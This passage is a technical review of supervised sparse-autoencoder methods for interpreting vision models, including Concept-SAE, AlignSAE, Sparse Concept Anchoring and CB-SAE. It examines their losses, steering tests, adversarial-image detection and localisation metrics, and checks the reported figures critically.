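For example, a man's beard might fill 10 of a photograph's 256 patches. The vision-language model detects the beard, so S is 1. ClipSeg outlines it, so M is 1 on those 10 patches and 0 elsewhere. If the tokenizer predicts a score of 0.9, the squared score error is 0.01. If its predicted mask is 0.8 on the beard patches, 0.1 on five neck patches and 0 everywhere else, the squared mask error, summed over patches, is 10·0.04 + 5·0.01 = 0.45.

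The aggregator then receives 0.9·0.8 = 0.72 at each beard patch and 0.09 at each neck patch, together with the maps of the other 36 concepts. It rebuilds as much of the activation as it can from these maps. The list has no label for neckties, eyeglasses or lighting, so the free latents have to represent most of what these add to the activation. To remove the beard, one sets its score to 0, which blanks its whole map, and decodes again.

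Adding a beard is harder because a well-trained tokenizer predicts a mask close to zero on a clean-shaven face. Raising the score to 1 then changes little, since the product of the score and the mask is still close to zero. The edit works only if the mask already marks some beard.

A mask also encodes more than whether a concept is present. It can hold less unlabelled information than the vectors of a concept embedding model, but the outline of a beard still reveals something about the jaw. The developers separately measure whether the masks fall on the right patches, using a localisation ratio.

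### Whether the two parts are orthogonal

The developers describe the supervised and free parts as two orthogonal components of the activation, but none of the three losses contains a term that enforces this. The separation depends on the order of training, which fits the named concepts first and then fits the free latents to whatever the concepts leave unexplained.

The example with 1,000 faces, where the model stores beards and neckties as the perpendicular vectors b and n, shows the effect of this order. Suppose "beard" is the only named concept and the decoder is linear with an offset. The second stage has to rebuild whole activations from the beard score alone, so it also predicts the average amount of necktie, which is 0.40 with a beard and 0.15 without. The difference is 0.25, so the decoder adds b + 0.25n for a beard, which is the same contaminated direction as the simplest CAV.

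The free part must supply the difference. Training in stages leaves its necktie strength uncorrelated with the beard score over all 1,000 faces, because the residual of a least-squares fit is always uncorrelated with the predictor. But the directions b + 0.25n and n are not orthogonal (their cosine is 0.24), and setting the beard score to zero also removes a quarter of the necktie vector n. The free part also contains information about beards. Among faces without a necktie, its strength along n is −0.40 if there is a beard and −0.15 if there is none.

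The real aggregator complicates this further because it contains an MLP, a small feedforward network with nonlinear units. Unlike in a standard SAE, a named concept is therefore not a single atom. Suppose one unit is active only when the inputs for beard and moustache add up to more than 1. It is active when both are 0.72, but setting either to zero switches it off. The effect of "beard" on the activation then depends on whether there is a moustache, so "beard" has no fixed direction that could be perpendicular to another. A more useful test is to train a classifier to detect beards from the free latents and measure how well it performs.

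Other methods build the separation into the loss. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-2 and questions about 1,000 invented people. They assigned one supervised latent to each of six relations, such as birth date or university, and left another 10,000 latents free. Their loss includes the sum of the squared correlations between every supervised latent and every free one. To test control, they added the atom for a different relation to the activation, which should make the model answer a question about a person's birth date with their university.

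With the penalty, 84.7% of these swaps succeeded. Without it, only 4.6% did, although the most active supervised latent was still the right one in about 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording, down from 91%. The result does not apply directly to Concept-SAE, because AlignSAE trains both groups of latents at the same time, and the free ones can encode a relation in place of the supervised ones while those are still learning it. But it does show that leakage can make an edit fail even when the supervised latents still mostly match their names.

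### Detecting perturbed images

The developers ran three diagnostic tests of the concept scores. One uses adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead the vision model. They made these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image x to

x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the classification loss and ε is a small number, so each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

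The test checks whether perturbed images can be detected from their concept scores. If a score s is treated as the probability that a concept is present, its entropy is −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s), which is 0 when the score is 0 or 1 and peaks at about 0.69 when the score is 0.5. Using entropy to separate perturbed images from clean ones gave an AUROC of 0.869 to 0.974, depending on the dataset and vision model, compared with 0.828 to 0.901 for the best baseline.

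The lowest AUROC, 0.869 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, is hard to reconcile with the average entropies at the layer used, which are 0.186 and 0.185 for the two groups of images. If entropy were normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, this AUROC would require the means to be about 1.6 standard deviations apart. With a gap of 0.001, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.0006, so nearly all images would need almost the same entropy. The averages are rounded, but the true gap could be at most twice as large.

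Less regular distributions could reconcile the numbers. Suppose every clean image had an entropy of 0.185, while 87% of the perturbed images had 0.190 and the other 13% had 0.160. The AUROC would be 0.87, even though the perturbed images would average only 0.186. The detector might also use the entropy of each concept separately, in which case increases and decreases could cancel in the average. The developers found that perturbations make some layers more confident about a few concepts and other layers less certain. In either case, the good AUROC does not mean that perturbations simply make the model less sure of its concepts.

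Ordinary mistakes fit that simple account better. At the last layer of the vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet, entropy averaged 0.166 for correct predictions and about 0.19 for wrong ones. Entropy also tends to fall with depth. On CelebA, it fell from 0.249 in the ViT's first layer to 0.208 in its last.

A further check on irrelevant concepts adds little. The developers define a concept as irrelevant if its score stays near zero on most images, then report that the entropy of these scores is near zero, which follows from the formula.

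The detection result is evidence that the scores respond to changes in the activations, but it is barely relevant to semantic faithfulness. Swapping the names "beard" and "freckles" would leave every entropy and the AUROC unchanged. The test also covers only a one-step attack that was not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep the entropy normal.

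### Correcting gender errors

The names matter in the second test, which used CelebA faces whose gender the vision model had misclassified. Men classified as women often had low scores for beard, moustache and Adam's apple. The developers raised the scores for beard and Adam's apple to 1, rebuilt the activation with the aggregator and replaced the original with it, which moved predictions to "male". For women classified as men, lowering the same scores to 0 moved predictions to "female". The edits worked better in deeper layers of the ViT, while in ResNet-18 they gave strong corrections in both shallow and deep layers.

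This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the edited part of the activation affects the model's output, but it is still weak evidence that this part represents a beard. When a man is classified as a woman, any edit that makes the activation more masculine will help correct the error, including an edit to a beard latent that also encodes neckties or short hair. Useful controls would be editing an unrelated concept, such as freckles, by the same amount and replacing the activation with an unedited reconstruction.

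A corrected prediction may also rest on a false premise. If the man has no beard, a score of 1 misdescribes the picture even though it leads to the right gender. Supervised latents can also control a model's answers without being accurate. Yang and colleagues tested a variant without the term that trains these latents to predict answers. The most active latent matched the relation in 17% of questions with unfamiliar wording, which is about chance. Swaps still succeeded 72% of the time, though they needed a strength of 100 instead of 2.

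### Finding fragile layers

The third test asks which layers are most vulnerable to perturbations. For each layer, the developers compared the distribution of concept scores on clean images with the distribution on perturbed ones, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance. For two distributions P and Q with average R = (P + Q)/2, this is

√(½KL(P ‖ R) + ½KL(Q ‖ R))

It is zero when the distributions are equal. If 70% of clean images and 50% of perturbed ones got a high beard score, the distance between these two splits would be about 0.14.

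They expected layers with larger distances to be more fragile. To check, they trained one layer at a time for two epochs on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, with all other layers frozen. If the distance identifies fragile layers, training the layers with the largest distances should raise accuracy on perturbed images the most. The last column below gives the rank correlation between distance and gain, calculated from the published figures for seven layers in each ViT and six in each ResNet-18. Gains are in percentage points.

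| Dataset and model | Layer with largest distance | Gain from training it | Best gain from one layer | Gain from all layers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT | 4 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 0.93 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 17 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 40.8 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0 | 16.5 | 18.0 | 23.2 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 25.2 | 0.83 |

The JS distance is a useful guide to which layer to retrain, but layer size may explain part of the ResNet results. The network's deepest convolutional layers have 64 times as many weights as those in its first stage, so they have more room to adapt. Ranking the ResNet layers by depth alone predicts the gains as well as the distance does on CelebA, where both correlations are 0.94, but less well on ImageNet (0.60 against 0.83). Layer size can't explain the ViT results because the ViT's layers are all the same size.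 For the ViT, the distance predicts the gains better than depth does on both CelebA, where depth's correlation is 0.79, and ImageNet, where it is 0.61.

It is less clear that distorted concepts cause the errors. If they did, the layers whose scores recover most after training should tend to gain the most accuracy. But in ResNet-18 on CelebA, layer 17 gained the most accuracy although its distance fell only from 0.109 to 0.106, while layer 5 gained the least although its distance fell from 0.066 to 0.035. Retraining may also have moved the activations away from those the tokenizer was trained on, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. Like entropy, the distance also would not change if the concepts' names were swapped.

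### Noisy labels and concepts without outlines

So two of the three tests cannot detect a wrongly named latent, and the gender edits can do so only partly. This matters because the labels come from models, and the tokenizer learns to reproduce the vision-language model's output. If that model tends to label men with dark jaws as bearded, the tokenizer will learn to do the same, and close agreement with the labels will look like success. The developers acknowledge that noisy labels could impose a misleading interpretation on the vision model, and expect the problem to shrink as labelling models improve. CelebA has its own annotations for goatees and moustaches, which provide an independent check for some concepts.

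They also acknowledge that some concepts have no outline, a problem that better labelling models would not solve. A segmentation model can mark a beard or a beak, but it is unclear what it should mark for "old", which depends on hair, skin and posture together, or for the lighting in a studio portrait. Any mask used as a target for such a concept is therefore arbitrary. Leaving these concepts to the free latents avoids the need for a mask but leaves them unnamed.

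### Reserving a place during training

Concept-SAE interprets a finished model, so it has to work with whatever arrangement of concepts training produced. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose a direction for a concept in advance and train the model to use it. Their models are tiny autoencoders that compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstruct the colour from them. The compressed vector z always has length one. The concept is "red", and its direction v is the first axis.

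The basic loss has three terms. The first is the reconstruction error. The second averages (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in a batch, which keeps the activations from crowding together. Because the exponent is so high, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds almost nothing. The third term, 1 − z·v, applies only to examples labelled "red" and pulls them towards the chosen axis. Other colours can lie wherever the first two terms allow.

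The labels are rare and deliberately unreliable. Pure red gets the label 8% of the time it appears, and an orange with half as much green as red gets it about 0.8% of the time. On average, a run had 83 labels in 96,064 training examples, or less than 0.1%. But there were only 512 different colours, so each appeared about 188 times, and pure red received about 15 labels. Because of this repetition, the percentage cannot be converted directly into a number of labelled photographs.

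Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. *Suppression* subtracts the part of an activation that points along v while the model runs. *Weight ablation* permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to the first axis or read from it. If the model rebuilds red as middle grey, the squared error should be 0.25, and if it produces a random colour, the error should average 0.33. These are the increases they measured:

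| Colour | Suppression | Ablation | Suppression, axis reserved | Ablation, axis reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the basic version, deleting the axis destroyed cyan as well as red. The labels had pulled red to one end of the axis, but nothing kept other colours off the axis. Cyan, the opposite of red, had ended up at the other end. Suppression acts only on activations that point towards red, so it spared cyan.

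The last two columns come from a version that reserves the first axis for red. It adds two terms that push every example, labelled or not, off that axis and away from its negative end. These terms are strong early in training and fade later, when the pull on the labelled examples becomes stronger. In this version, deleting the axis removed only red. Concept-SAE, like the version without these terms, trains a latent to represent its concept but has no term that keeps other content out, so deleting that latent could remove more than the concept.

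The table shows one model for each version, selected from 60 trained with different random seeds. The researchers kept the models that no other model beat on every criterion, then chose the one with the most selective edit. They measured selectivity as the R² between the damage to each colour and a power of its similarity to red. Across all 60 runs, this R² was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression in the basic version but 0.86 ± 0.15 for ablation with a reserved axis, so permanent deletion is less dependable than the table suggests.

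The same approach works for a concept that needs more than one direction. In another experiment, labels confined vivid colours to a plane formed by two axes, where the colours became ordered by hue. Deleting both axes raised the error by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and left black, grey and white intact.

Sparse Concept Anchoring gives stronger evidence than Concept-SAE that the model depends on the named direction, because removing the axis also removes red. But it requires control over the model's training, which people who study CLIP or DINOv2 do not have. Fraser and Wielopolski had to adjust the weights of the loss terms by hand during training, and found no fixed weights that worked well.

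A colour autoencoder is also an unusually easy case, because all information must pass through the four or five numbers that the method controls. In a transformer, residual connections might let a concept bypass the layer where its place is reserved. The researchers leave open whether anchoring can prevent this, and how many concepts a model can hold in fixed places before its performance drops.

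## Adding missing concepts to a trained dictionary

Concept-SAE trains its named concepts first and leaves everything else to free latents. CB-SAE works in the opposite order, starting with an ordinary SAE, deleting the latents that seem least useful, and then adding supervised latents only for concepts missing from the remaining latents. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues introduced CB-SAE in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared online in December 2025 and at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

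They began by surveying an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. They gave each latent a name and two scores. Interpretability measures how well the name fits the images that activate the latent most. Steerability measures how well increasing the latent's activation makes a second model's output mention the named concept. Only 18.84% of the latents scored above average on both. The SAE also seemed to lack many concepts. Its latents' names included 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, a dataset of objects and simpler visual attributes, but only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words.

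### Naming a latent with CLIP-Dissect

The names come from CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, developed for the neurons of vision models. It needs a collection of images and a list of candidate names, but no labels:

1. CLIP computes an activation for every image and every name. The dot product of the two indicates how well a name t fits an image x, and a softmax over all the names turns these products into probabilities p(t|x).
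2. The vision model processes the same images, which gives the latent's strength on each one.
3. The latent gets the name that best fits the images with the highest strengths.

The measure of fit in the last step is

Σₓ log(1 + w(x)(p(t|x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

The weight w(x) falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. Because the weights stay below 1, an image that doesn't fit the name at all lowers the sum by at most about 6.2, so one mismatched image cannot rule out a good name. In the second term, p(t) averages how well the name fits the strongest images of each latent in the layer. On a dataset of faces, "face" would fit the strongest images of a beard latent perfectly, but it would also fit those of most other latents, so "beard" can still score higher.

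Kulkarni and colleagues use the winning name's fit, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the interpretability score.

CLIP-Dissect correctly named the class for 95% of the neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one class. Two evaluators rated its descriptions of randomly chosen hidden neurons 0.655 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. One typical mistake was to name an object that merely accompanies the concept, such as "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes.

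### Steering with a white image

For the second score, Kulkarni and colleagues adapted a test from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). The test uses LLaVA, in which a vision encoder passes its patch activations to a language model that answers questions about the image. Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the strength of a latent for pencils in every patch, the poem became one about pencils.

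In the version for CB-SAE, LLaVA names what the image shows in one word while the chosen latent is set to a strength of 50 in every patch. The other latents either keep the strengths they have for a white image or are set to zero, and the paper calls the second option unit-vector steering. A text model turns the answer and the latent's CLIP-Dissect name into vectors, and the steerability score is the cosine between them. Near misses therefore get partial credit, as when a latent named "heel" produced the answer "foot". Another latent, named "canine", produced the unrelated answer "computer".

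A low score can mean that the latent has little effect or the wrong name. But a latent can score highly without being disentangled, because a white image contains no other concept that the change could disturb, and a one-word answer can name only one concept. If turning up a beard latent also added a moustache, LLaVA could still answer "beard" and the latent would get the highest score.

Pach and colleagues also tried an edit that could reveal side effects. In a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, they gave the knife latent negative strengths. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still mentioned the board and the strawberries. They report this as an example and don't count how often other objects changed.

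### What the survey measured

The survey sorted the latents into four groups, where "high" means above the average for all latents:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most latents are not directly useful for explanation or control. But because they use averages as thresholds, the share of latents above both is almost certain to be small. About 39% of the latents exceed the average interpretability and 44% exceed the average steerability, so 17% would exceed both if the scores were unrelated. If every latent improved by the same amount, the averages would rise too and the share would stay the same.

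They also tried a fixed threshold for steerability, set at the average score of CLIP's own neurons. That average was 0.173, compared with 0.232 for the SAE's latents. With this threshold, the share that was high on both scores rose to 29.14%.

The table is better evidence that the two scores are only weakly related. High steerability was found in 49% of the latents with high interpretability and 41% of the rest. A fitting name is therefore a poor guide to whether steering a latent will change LLaVA's answer as intended.

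The paper describes the latents that are low on both scores as largely inactive, but its other results don't support this. Only 4 of the 65,536 latents never activated. Setting a single latent from this group to zero raised the reconstruction error by 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ on average, four times as much as doing the same to one that was high on both scores. These latents seem to hold information that the SAE needs, even if no short name fits it.

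### Counting the missing concepts

To find missing concepts, the team ran CLIP-Dissect with five lists of names. A concept counts as present if CLIP-Dissect assigns its name to at least one latent.

| List | Concepts | Present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96% |
| VLG-CBM, related to ImageNet | 4,729 | 3,445 | 73% |
| DECIDER, related to ImageNet | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 1,857 | 62% |
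| Common English words | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28% |

This share measures how varied the names are, and it can be too high or too low. It is unrelated to the coverage that Rocchi and colleagues compute from concept cones.

It can be too low because each latent gets only one name. If a list contains both "sofa" and "couch", a single latent for sofas leaves one of them missing. Longer lists have more near-synonyms, and a list of 20,000 common words must also include many that no photograph shows, such as "because".

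Measured coverage can be too high because every latent gets a name, even if it fits badly. Random names for the 65,536 latents would cover practically all of Broden and about 96% of the 20,000 words, far more than the real SAE did. The SAE's 96% coverage of Broden is therefore weak evidence that it represents those concepts well. The 73% and 55% figures are more relevant because the SAE was trained on ImageNet and these lists describe ImageNet, but requiring names to meet a minimum fit would make the figures more convincing.

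### Pruning the dictionary and adding to it

CB-SAE sums each latent's two scores, keeps the 30,000 latents with the highest sums and deletes the other 35,536. The user then supplies a list of concepts; the experiments use the 4,729 from VLG-CBM. CB-SAE removes from this list any concept that already names a retained latent and adds one supervised latent for each of the rest.

For LLaVA-1.5, the finished dictionary has 32,169 latents, so about 2,169 are supervised. The full SAE lacked only 1,284 of the listed concepts. By these counts, roughly 900 of the additions replace concepts that pruning removed.

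For an activation a, the combined model computes

z = σ(W_enc(a − b))

s = E(a − b)

â = W_dec z + D·top₅(s) + b

The first line is the pruned SAE, with σ as its sparsity rule. Its weights stay frozen because its latents have already passed the selection. E and D are the new encoder and decoder. E computes a score for every supervised concept, stored in s, but the reconstruction uses only the five highest scores, which keeps it sparse.

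Training needs a target for each score. A small CLIP model, ViT-B/16, supplies it by comparing the image with the concept's name, so nobody has to label any images. Three losses then train different weights:

| Loss | What it compares | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | a with â | E and D |
| Interpretability | s with CLIP's targets | E |
| Steerability | E(â − b) with CLIP's targets | D |

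The reconstruction loss is the usual squared error. It updates both new parts, because both affect â, and trains them to make up for what the deleted latents contributed.

For each concept, the interpretability loss compares the concept's scores over a batch of images with CLIP's targets for those images. It normalises both sets of values, cubes every entry, and decreases as the cosine similarity between the two sets increases. Cubing gives more weight to images where the concept is strong, since an entry four times as large as another becomes 64 times as large. D is not used to compute the concept scores, so this loss does not update it.

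The steerability loss is cyclic. It passes the reconstruction back through E and tests whether the concepts can still be read from it. This loss updates only D, because D determines how the activation changes when a user changes a score. Updating E as well could make it worse at reading concepts from the original activations. Training alternates between the three losses, using a separate optimiser for each, so they don't need to be weighted against each other.

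This training never turns a concept up or down, so the cyclic loss rewards steering only indirectly. It can miss an unwanted concept mixed into an atom. In the earlier toy example, the encoder row for "beard" was (1, −0.75, 0), the beard atom was (1, 0, 0) and the hat atom was (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose D's beard atom were instead (1.6, 0.8, 0), the original plus the hat atom. Its beard score would still be correct, at 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. If "hat" is also a supervised concept, its score will be too high and the loss will push D to correct the mistake. But if a frozen latent represents hats, the cyclic loss doesn't include its score, and only the reconstruction error penalizes the extra hat.

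Including the cyclic loss raised steerability by 2.9%. Only the supervised latents can benefit from this loss, because the others are frozen. If the figure is an average over all 32,169 latents with unit-vector steering, the supervised latents' steerability must have risen from about 0.12 to 0.23.

The targets may also be too coarse. CLIP scores the whole image, whereas LLaVA works with patches. Pach and colleagues trained their steering SAE on activations from two random positions in each image. If CB-SAE pairs such activations directly with CLIP's targets, a patch of wall behind a bearded man also gets a high target for "beard". Concept-SAE uses masks to avoid this.

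### Results on three models

Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-SAE on two versions of LLaVA and on UnCLIP, which generates a new image from the activation of an existing one. LLaVA-1.5 and UnCLIP use CLIP as their vision encoder, and LLaVA-MORE uses DINOv2. Since UnCLIP produces no text, its steerability score compares the steered image with the 16 images that activate the latent most, so that score is not on the same scale as the LLaVA scores.

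| Model | Dictionary | CLIP-Dissect | Steering, unit vector | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE | SAE | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.177 |
| LLaVA-MORE | CB-SAE | 0.291 | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | SAE | 0.058 | 0.642 | 0.654 |
| UnCLIP | CB-SAE | 0.092 | 0.659 | 0.664 |

CB-SAE scores higher in every comparison. The paper reports average gains of 32.1% for interpretability and 14.5% for steerability, but the steerability figure contains an arithmetic error. On LLaVA-MORE, the two steerability scores rose by 7.3% and 6.8%, an average of about 7%. The paper gives 14.0%, which is their sum. Correcting this lowers the overall steerability gain to about 12.2%. The CVPR version by Kulkarni and colleagues has the same scores and repeats the 14.5% figure.

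Even 12.2% describes none of the three models well, since the gains were 27.5% on LLaVA-1.5, 7.0% on LLaVA-MORE and 2.1% on UnCLIP.

A latent that steers one model also doesn't necessarily steer another. Across 1,329 supervised concepts shared by the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions, the correlation between the two steerability scores was only 0.06. Some disagreement is expected because the versions use different CLIP models and layers and measure steerability differently, but the scores show almost no agreement.

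### Where the gains come from

Deleting the latents with the lowest scores raises the average score, whatever one adds afterwards. Separate averages for LLaVA-1.5 show how much of the improvement this explains:

| Latents | CLIP-Dissect | Steering, unit vector | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
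| Supervised | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| All of CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The retained latents alone reach 0.238 on CLIP-Dissect, so 93% of the gain comes from pruning. Pruning also accounts for the entire gain in steerability, because the supervised latents slightly lower the average. The main comparison is therefore mostly between an SAE and the better half of its own latents.

The scores used for pruning probably differed from those reported. Pruning by interpretability alone gave a final CLIP-Dissect score of 0.233, lower than the 0.244 from using both criteria. With identical scores, this could happen only if the supervised latents had done far worse in that run. A simpler explanation is that the two sets of scores used different CLIP models or lists of names. They still measure nearly the same thing, so the pruning largely determines the reported score.

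Two other measurements are less exposed to this problem. The monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent resemble one another, was not used in the selection and rose by 7.5 to 10% on the three models. CLIP also lost little accuracy when reconstructions replaced its activations. It classified 74.07% of ImageNet images correctly with the original SAE's reconstructions and 73.78% with CB-SAE's. Matching the SAE this closely with half the latents is useful, but it is unclear how much the supervised latents contributed, because the comparison does not include the pruned SAE alone.

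The supervised latents steer less well than the retained ones, but the comparison is unfair because only the retained latents had to pass a selection. The supervised latents do better than the original SAE's average (0.231 versus 0.198 for unit-vector steering).

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the supervised latents also have the harder concepts, which the retained latents lacked. This probably explains only part of the gap, because the average was barely higher, at 0.238, in another run where they left out the SAE and gave every concept on the list a supervised latent, including the easier ones.

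Another possible reason is that the frozen latents already represent part of what the supervised latents are meant to capture. If latents for dark beards and grey beards already reconstruct most of what a goatee adds to an activation, the reconstruction loss trains the new goatee latent to add only the remainder. That may be too little to change LLaVA's answer.

### CLIP as teacher and judge

The supervised latents have the highest CLIP-Dissect score, 0.323, but both the score and their training loss reward agreement with CLIP. On LLaVA-1.5, the activations also come from CLIP. If CLIP tends to misclassify men with dark jaws as bearded, a latent that reproduces this error will score higher than one that doesn't.

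The judge is a larger CLIP model than the teacher, and CB-SAE stayed 51 to 58% ahead of the SAE when the judge was replaced with other models that match images to text, including SigLIP and Perception Encoder. The gain on LLaVA-MORE was similar, even though DINOv2 was never trained on text. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one judge. But all the judges were trained on images paired with text, so they may make the same mistakes. Most of the measured gain also comes from pruning.

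Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined the score's weaknesses in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. (Weng also co-developed CLIP-Dissect and CB-SAE.) The researchers took concepts that correctly describe a unit and made them too broad by adding random images until twice as many had the label. A reliable score should then fall. The family of scores that CLIP-Dissect uses fell for only 59% of the units, but for 96% when they removed half the correct labels instead. They class it as borderline because it passes with some settings and fails with others.

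This matters for a beard latent affected by the absorption described earlier, which responds to every beard except goatees. The 100 images that activate it most strongly can all show beards. The label "beard" will then fit them perfectly, and the score won't reflect the goatees that the latent misses.

Oikarinen and colleagues also advise scoring a name on different images from those used to choose it. CLIP-Dissect scores the best name by its fit to the same images used to choose it, which favours long lists of names.

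The paper defines both scores using the name that CLIP-Dissect assigns, even for a supervised latent. If a latent trained for "goatee" responds to all beards, CLIP-Dissect may name it "beard", and the latent can then do well on both scores without representing the concept the user asked for. A direct test of semantic faithfulness would keep the intended name and count how often the latent is right.

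Another result raises doubts about what the interpretability score measures in some SAEs. The team repeated the experiment with a TopK SAE in which 52,965 of the 65,536 latents never activated, leaving 12,571 that did. If CB-SAE again kept about 30,000 latents, more than 17,000 of those had never activated before. The paper reports that all of the kept latents activated afterwards, which is possible because deleting other latents can move them into the top k. But a latent that never activates has no top-activating images, so it is hard to see what its name or interpretability score could have meant when CB-SAE selected it.

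### Separating the two groups with a loss

CB-SAE avoids duplicates only by leaving out concepts whose names are already taken. It has no loss that keeps supervised latents apart from retained ones. AlignSAE, Yang and colleagues' method for language models, instead penalises correlations between the two groups. Kulkarni and colleagues describe AlignSAE as concurrent work that independently arrived at a similar idea.

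AlignSAE also begins with ordinary SAE training and adds supervision afterwards, but its second stage keeps training all the latents. This stage uses the usual SAE loss and the correlation penalty, plus a term that makes the right supervised latent the most active and another that trains a small network to predict the answer from the supervised latents alone. Without the first stage, latents matched their relations on held-out questions about as well (97.0%, compared with 95.4% with it), but the sparsity loss was about 13 times as high.

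The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8% for the swaps between relations described earlier, but the detailed results support 84.7%. The success rate rose from 54% at an edit strength of 1 to 85% at 2, then fell to 23% at 10. In a harder task that chains two relations, such as "the classmate of the mentor of Barbara", AlignSAE's swaps worked about four times as often as those of an ordinary SAE, and more often than edits along the directions of a linear probe.

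A swap is a stricter test than the white image because the edit has to overcome a relation already present in the question, and the answer must be the correct fact, not just a related word. For vision models, a similar test would turn a necktie into a scarf in a real photograph and check that the beard stays the same.

The correlation penalty may not transfer to photographs as easily. Each of AlignSAE's questions concerns exactly one of six relations, and every person has all six, so knowing the relation doesn't help identify the person. But accurate latents for beards and neckties are correlated, as in the example with 1,000 faces. If the beard latent were supervised and a free latent represented neckties, the penalty would push at least one of them to become less accurate.

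## Whether a concept is tied to the right place in the image

Concept-SAE's masks are meant to tie a "beard" latent to the beard. But people who call a latent localised can mean three different things:

- The latent is active on the patches that show the beard.
- The latent contributes to the reconstruction only on those patches, so removing it leaves the rest of the face unchanged.
- The beard itself activates the latent, so covering the beard would switch it off and covering something else would not.

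Any one of these can hold while another fails. Suppose attention copies information about a man's necktie to the patches of his chin, because men in neckties often have beards. A beard latent could then be active on the right patches but stay active when a grey box covers the beard. In another model, the beard might activate a latent on a patch of wall behind the man, so the evidence is right but the position is wrong. In Concept-SAE, the mask could outline the beard perfectly while the aggregator turns an edit to the beard concept into a change around the eyes. An ordinary SAE avoids this problem at its own layer because it decodes each patch separately, though later layers can still spread the effect of an edit.

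### Overlap with a mask

The usual measure of position is *intersection over union* (IoU). Network Dissection, a method from 2017 for naming the neurons of convolutional networks, used it to compare activation maps with outlines drawn by people. If A is the set of patches where a latent is active and M is the set that shows the concept,

IoU = |A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|

Suppose a beard fills 10 patches, and a latent is active on 8 of them and on 4 patches of neck. The two sets share 8 patches and cover 14 in total, so the IoU is 0.57. A latent that is active on all 60 patches of the face covers the whole beard but has an IoU of only 0.17.

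A high IoU doesn't show which concept a latent represents, because latents for "beard", "brown" and "hairy texture" can all be active on the same patches. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) raises this problem for textures and colours. It addresses the problem by changing the activation along a latent's atom and reconstructing the image, which can show whether the colour or the texture changes. IoU also doesn't show what activated the latent.

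### Concept-SAE's localisation ratio

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, measure localisation by reconstruction error instead of overlap. They take â_c, the activation rebuilt from the named concepts alone, and compare its errors in two regions of CelebA photographs:

localisation ratio = (mean squared error of â_c on the background) / (mean squared error of â_c on the face)

All the named concepts are facial, so a well-localised method should rebuild the face better than the background, and the ratio of background error to face error should be above 1. For example, an error of 0.6 on the background and 0.4 on the face gives a ratio of 1.5. The only baseline is a concept embedding model trained without masks.

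| ResNet-18 layer | Concept-SAE | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.472 | 1.019 |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 1.395 | 1.002 |

The difference is consistent, but it is hard to tell how much is due to localisation, because the ratio doesn't correct for how difficult each region is to rebuild. Faces in CelebA are similar to one another, while backgrounds range from plain walls to crowds. For example, if the activations have a variance of 0.7 on the face and 1.0 on the background, and a method's errors are 0.5 and 0.7, the ratio is 1.4. Yet the method explains about 29% of the variance on the face and 30% on the background, so it does not favour the face.

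The baseline only partly controls for this. Its ratio is close to 1 on the same photographs, which could mean that the two regions are equally hard. But Ding and colleagues show an example in which the baseline also rebuilds the text behind a person, so it may have reached a ratio of 1 by rebuilding a harder background well. A better control would be a decoder that returns the average activation for every photograph, since any ratio above 1 would then come from the regions themselves.

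The ratio also pools all the concepts and the whole face. If the "beard" score helped rebuild the eyes, the error on the face would still fall and the ratio would rise. To test a single concept such as "beard", one could set its score to zero and measure what share of the resulting change in â_c falls on the beard.

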